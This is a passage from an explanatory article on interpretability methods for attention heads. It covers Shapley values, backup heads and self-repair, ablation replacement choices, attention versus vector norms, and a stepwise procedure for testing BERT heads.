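| neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Removing head 1 lowers overall performance by 20 points, removing head 2 has no effect, and removing both lowers it by 40. Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that head 2 does nothing useful, although it can perform role A as well as head 1 can. The head importance score has the same weakness, since it is also computed for each head with all the others in place.

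The overall figures also don't show which role the model lost with head 1. If head 2 performed B instead of A, every number in the last column would be the same.

Removing both heads at least shows that removing them one at a time misses part of what they contribute. The joint loss of 40 points is 20 more than the two separate losses combined, so the heads must be able to stand in for each other on some inputs.

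### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to heads, start with every head off and switch them on one at a time, noting how much accuracy each one adds. A head's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders:

$$\varphi_h=\frac{1}{H!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[V\big(S_{\pi,h}\cup\{h\}\big)-V\big(S_{\pi,h}\big)\Big]$$

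Here $H$ is the number of heads, $\pi$ is an order, $S_{\pi,h}$ is the set of heads already on when head $h$ has its turn, and $V$ is the accuracy with a given set of heads on. Two heads have two possible orders:

| Order | Head 1 adds | Head 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| head 1, then head 2 | 40 | 0 |
| head 2, then head 1 | 20 | 20 |
| average | 30 | 10 |

Head 2 now gets some credit, and the values add up to 40, the full difference between having both heads and having neither. The losses from removing each head alone add up to only 20. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved that neither leave-one-out values nor attention weights can be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case.

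Shapley values still don't reveal the roles. In a different model, three quarters of the inputs could need a role that only head 1 performs, and the rest a role that only head 2 performs. The Shapley values would again be 30 and 10, although neither head has two roles and the heads share no role. Removing one head at a time does distinguish the models, because it lowers the score by 20 and 0 points in the first model and by 30 and 10 in the second. The removal results are therefore worth reporting alongside the Shapley values.

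Calculating exact Shapley values for 144 heads would require testing $2^{144}$ combinations of heads, or about $2\times10^{43}$. *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) used Shapley values to find heads that cause interference between languages in multilingual models. Removing those heads improved performance by as much as 24.7%.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the method to all 144 heads of BERT. They trained a classifier to pick the grammatical sentence from two that tested the same construction, such as the agreement in "Many girls insulted themselves". They shuffled the sentences so that the two usually differed in other words too. To keep BERT's original knowledge largely intact, they left its weights fixed and trained small added matrices. They then estimated each head's value for each of 67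 grammatical constructions.

They made this feasible by sampling random orders and stopping once they were reasonably sure whether a head's value was positive or negative. They also stopped removing heads when fewer than half were left. By a rough calculation, which is not theirs, this last shortcut gives too little credit to heads that have a stand-in. If two heads are interchangeable, then half the time a full calculation tests each one after the other has been removed. With the shortcut, this happens only about a quarter of the time.

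### Sorting the inputs by role

The simplest way to find the heads' roles in the example is to test A and B inputs separately. On A inputs, removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the score by 40 points. On B inputs, removing head 1 lowers the score by 40 points, and removing head 2 has no effect. Both heads can therefore perform A, but only head 1 can perform B. The Shapley values for heads 1 and 2 are 20 and 20 on A inputs, and 40 and 0 on B inputs.

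Sorting the inputs by role works only if the researcher already knows the roles. Suppose the researcher sorts them by length instead, and half of the inputs in each group happen to need role A. Both groups will then show losses of 20, 0 and 40 points, just as the full set did, and the researcher won't be able to tell from these numbers that length was the wrong property to sort by. Many real inputs also need several roles at once. "Maria baked two cakes" has a subject and an object, so it doesn't belong to just one group.

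Fekete and Bjerva's grouping of 67 constructions comes close to sorting them by role. They grouped constructions for which the same heads had high values, then switched off the top ten heads for each construction and measured accuracy on all the others. They ran this test on the six of BERT's ten groups that had a counterpart in RoBERTa. In three of the six, accuracy fell significantly more on constructions from the same group than on others. This happened in only two of 125 random groups.

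Related constructions therefore depend on some of the same heads, but the groups did not separate areas of grammar cleanly. One group in BERT contained 25 of the 67 constructions, from nine areas of grammar. In RoBERTa, one group combined agreement between determiners and nouns ("this sketch") with agreement between subjects and verbs ("the students perform"). A head that matters for both might have two roles, or just one, tracking whether a word is singular or plural.

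A description of a role can also fit the chosen inputs and fail on others. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) criticises explanations based on a narrow set of text formats. Its example is the name task, in which GPT-2 small has to predict that Anna gave the keys to Tom. According to the usual account, the model finds all the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs the remaining one. If a sentence mentions both Anna and Tom twice, this procedure leaves no name to output. Such sentences are a good test of the account, but a researcher who uses only the standard format will never try them.

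### When other heads compensate

Head 2 in the example performs role A all the time. In a real model, it might do so only when head 1 is missing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found heads like this in GPT-2 small. In the name task, a few "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. Some other heads copy it only when researchers switch off the name movers.

If head 2 were a backup of this kind, all the accuracies in the first table would stay the same. Testing every combination of heads therefore can't show whether two heads share a role in the intact model or whether one takes it over only when the other is removed. To find out, researchers need to examine what head 2 contributes while head 1 is still working.

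A prediction can also recover without any head taking over the missing role. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied two later heads in GPT-2 small that work against the name movers by lowering the probability of names the model is about to predict. Removing three name movers left these two heads with less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the recovery.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when a whole attention layer is removed from a language model with 7 billion parameters, other attention layers can compensate. Using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they measured how much each layer's output directly favoured the model's chosen word, and how much the model's score for that word fell without the layer. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer can also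 disrupt later ones, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

In the cases examined closely, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. The model compensated in this way even though its developers had trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. Google trained BERT with dropout, so there is no reason to expect less compensation in BERT.

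Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models. They compared the change in the model's score for the correct next token, called its logit, with the change in the head's direct effect (DE) on that score:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the score. Removing it changes the direct effect by −0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the fall in the score is less than half of the head's contribution.

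On average, many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so the prediction improved without the head.

Some self-repair doesn't involve other heads at all. Before the model calculates its scores, it divides the vector for each token by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a helpful head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything else in the vector counts for more:

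$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. It falls by less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other part of the model has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

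None of these four studies examined BERT, but similar effects are possible there because BERT rescales its vectors after every attention layer and every feed-forward network. Budhraja and colleagues found that BERT's remaining heads compensate for pruned ones, but this happened during fine-tuning, when the heads' weights could change. The models above compensated immediately, with their weights fixed.

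### What to put in the head's place

To remove a head, researchers have to replace its output with something. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several options, including these five:

| Method | Replacement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| zero | a vector of zeros | later layers may never normally receive this |
| mean | the head's average output over a set of inputs | keeps whatever those inputs have in common |
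| resample | the head's output on another random input | varies with the input chosen |
| counterfactual | the head's output on an altered version of the input | someone has to design the alteration |
| optimal | a constant chosen to do the least damage | someone has to search for it |

An invented example shows why it matters whether a head's output is replaced with zero or with its mean. A head adds 5.1 to a number when a sentence has a direct object and 4.9 when it doesn't, and later layers have adapted during training to a value of about 5. The head's role in detecting objects accounts for the difference of 0.2. Replacing the output with zero changes the number by about 5 and may disrupt layers that have nothing to do with objects. If half of the sentences have objects, the mean is 5.0, and replacing the output with the mean changes the number by only 0.1.

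The mean can also hide a role. If the researcher calculates it only from sentences with objects, it is 5.1, and using it as the replacement changes nothing in those sentences, so the head will look irrelevant to objects. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this property as an advantage because it lets researchers isolate a narrow task and ignore general grammatical processing. But someone studying BERT's grammatical heads needs to examine that processing.

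*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both methods and found that replacing the removed parts with zeros was too aggressive, because the researchers then had to keep more of the model to maintain its performance. Zeros can therefore make a head seem necessary to a task when it isn't.

In image classifiers, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than means. Zeros can also cause more of the rescaling described above. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, contributed most. Replacing its output with zeros amplified the rest of the vector on all of these tokens, while the mean did so on 99% and resampling on 91%. For another head, zeros sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though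 the head had been supporting it.

Several of the BERT results come from zeroing heads, including those of Michel and colleagues and of Fekete and Bjerva, who acknowledge that some of the damage may come from the zeros themselves. Kovaleva and colleagues avoid zeros by making a head's attention uniform, but this tests only whether BERT needs the head to select particular tokens, so a head that passes on a useful average of the whole text would appear unimportant.

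### Attention is not contribution

Identifying a head's roles from its attention weights, without ablation, leaves out what the head passes on. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that SEP often receives a lot of attention but contributes little, and they found similar mismatches for ordinary words. Token $j$ adds $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ to a head's output, which is the attention weight multiplied by a transformed vector. In one head in BERT's second layer, the length of $f(x_j)$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so with equal attention one token could contribute 13 times as much as another. The length varied most in this head. On average across all heads, the standard deviation was 22% of the mean length.

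Some of this variation is systematic, with BERT giving common words shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and its average vector length, but almost none (0.06) between rarity and attention weight. When they left out special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. A head that attends to "the" may therefore contribute much less than a head that gives the same attention to "sonata".

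For a German-to-English translation model, the researchers compared both measures with known word alignments, which pair German words with their English equivalents. The lengths of the weighted vectors matched these alignments more accurately than the attention weights did.

Vector lengths are still not enough to separate a head's roles. They measure how much a token contributes but not what it contributes, and large contributions from two tokens can cancel out. A head also applies the same transformation to a token regardless of role. If two roles both make a head attend to the verb, the vector it passes on differs only by the attention weight. Whether that vector serves one purpose or two then depends on how later layers use it.

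### Computations that span several heads

All of these methods assume that a single head is the right unit to credit. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 ICML paper, examines this assumption in a setting where the correct computation is known. The researchers trained transformers on artificial sequences that combine several independent hidden processes, or factors. To predict the next token, a model must track each factor separately, and it represents the factors in perpendicular directions of its vectors.

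Each factor need not have its own heads, because the correct computation determines only what all the heads together contribute to each factor. A head may specialise in one factor, share one with other heads, or contribute to several. Which of these happens depends on the statistics of the hidden processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

A simple case shows how two heads can share two independent jobs. Suppose a token $d$ places back should have a weight of $0.7^d$ for factor 1, and a weight of the same size but alternating sign for factor 2. Attention weights can't be negative, so no single head can produce the second pattern. Two heads can produce both patterns if one attends only to tokens at even distances and the other only to those at odd distances. The weights below are not yet scaled to add up to 1.

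| Places back | Head 1 | Head 2 | Factor 1: sum | Factor 2: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.34 |

Head 2 passes on its information about factor 2 with the sign reversed, so the model adds the two heads' outputs for factor 1 and takes their difference for factor 2. Neither head's attention looks like the pattern for either factor, and removing either head damages both factors. Labelling each head with two roles would be correct but would leave out the computation that the heads perform only as a pair.

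The paper proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines where the heads attend with what they pass on about a factor. A measure of this kind would recover the last two columns in this example. Using it requires knowing which directions represent which factor. The researchers could work that out for their artificial sequences, but nobody has a complete list of factors for BERT.

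In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, without specifying the units in advance. Each head in a layer has its own query matrix, but these matrices can be laid side by side to form one wide matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues split this wide matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in a token's vector and can affect the queries of every head. They did the same with the model's other matrices.

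The pieces were trained so that the model would need as few as possible for any input. The model also had to keep working with any combination of the unneeded pieces switched off, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. This stricter form of joint ablation makes a backup harder to miss.

In the layer the researchers examined most closely, no query or key piece lay exclusively in one head. They point out that this alone is weak evidence, because a piece can have weights in a head without doing anything important there, so they tested one behaviour directly. One head in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so it would normally be called the layer's previous-token head. But when they removed a single query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query pieces had no noticeable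 effect.

The heads that read from recent tokens were mostly not redundant, because they tended to read different information. Removing just the "previous-token head" would therefore disrupt only part of the behaviour.

In the two-role example, one piece might perform role A in both heads and another might perform role B in head 1. Removing either piece would lower performance by 20 points and removing both would lower it by 40, so removing one piece at a time would correctly measure each piece's contribution. This would fail if the two heads performed role A in unrelated ways, because each head would then have its own piece for role A, and either piece could make up for the loss of the other.

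The pieces can also have several functions. The query piece responsible for attention to recent tokens also helps several heads attend to earlier punctuation. Its effect depends on the key piece it is paired with, so researchers may need to credit pairs of pieces instead of single ones.

### Why researchers still use heads

Heads take much less work to test than these alternatives. Removing BERT-base's 144 heads one at a time requires only 144 evaluations of an existing model, whereas parameter decomposition and sparse autoencoders have to be trained and checked before use. Bushnaq and colleagues' model was also smaller than BERT-base, with a third as many layers.

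The architecture also defines each head, so "head 8-10 of BERT-base" refers to the same weights in every study that uses the original pretrained model. Two groups that use a learned decomposition instead may get different units from the same model if they choose different settings.

Some heads have a clear main role, as head 8-10 does with direct objects. Even in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, one query piece, which helps to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", was mostly in a single head, with a smaller share in a second and almost none elsewhere.

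Labels for whole heads can also remain accurate when the inputs change. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits that copy words of different frequencies. In Pythia-1b, every head they had labelled an induction head belonged to the core that most frequency bands share, and in Pythia-410m, seven of eight did.

HeadVis, a tool published on Anthropic's interpretability research website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, lets users plot all of a model's heads on several measures at once. Its developers note that heads with extreme values are often the ones doing something interpretable. Looking for extreme values is a good way to find candidates, but heads chosen this way are weak evidence of how common clear roles are among the others.

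### Testing a BERT head

The procedure below would deal with most of these problems. The researcher starts with a candidate role for the head, such as linking objects to verbs.

1. **Write several sets of inputs for each role.** For direct objects, one set could have the object just after the verb, another could put several words between them, and a third could put the object first, as in "the cakes that Maria baked". Add sentences of similar length that have no object, and sets for any other roles the head might have. Decide on the sets before looking at the results.

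2. **Measure what the head contributes in the intact model.** Use the lengths of the weighted vectors as well as the attention weights, and do the same for other heads that might share the role. This helps to distinguish a head that already performs the role from a backup.

3. **Remove the head alone and then with others.** Pairing one head with each of the other 143 is quick, while testing all pairs of heads would take 10,296 combinations. Some roles may have more than one backup, so it is worth trying larger groups of heads that behave alike. The head importance score can suggest which heads to include but shouldn't settle the matter, since the parts that Li and Subramani selected depended heavily on the scoring method.

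4. **Try more than one replacement.** Compare zeros with the mean and with outputs from other inputs. Calculate the mean from sentences both with and without the role. If only zeros cause a loss, the head's usual level of output may matter more than its role.

5. **Repeat the test on several fine-tuned models.** Prasanna and colleagues' five runs per task kept noticeably different heads, so a result from one run may not hold in the next. If the models also had separate pretraining, head 10 in one need not correspond to head 10 in another, because the heads in a layer have no fixed order. Researchers then have to match them by what they do.

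6. **Compare the result with random heads.** Choose the same number of heads from the same layers, with outputs of similar size. Being the most important head in a layer isn't enough, since each of twelve equally important heads has a one in twelve chance of coming first. For a pair of heads in one layer, the other ten heads provide 45 pairs for comparison.

The researcher can then make a separate claim for each role, depending on what happens to the inputs that need it:

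| Result, compared with random heads | What it supports |
|---|---|
| removing the head alone causes a larger loss | the model needs this head for the role |
| only removing two heads together does, and both contribute in the intact model | the two heads are redundant for the role |
| only removing two heads together does, and one contributes only after the other is gone | one head is a backup for the other |
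| no removal does | these heads are not needed for the role, or there are more backups |
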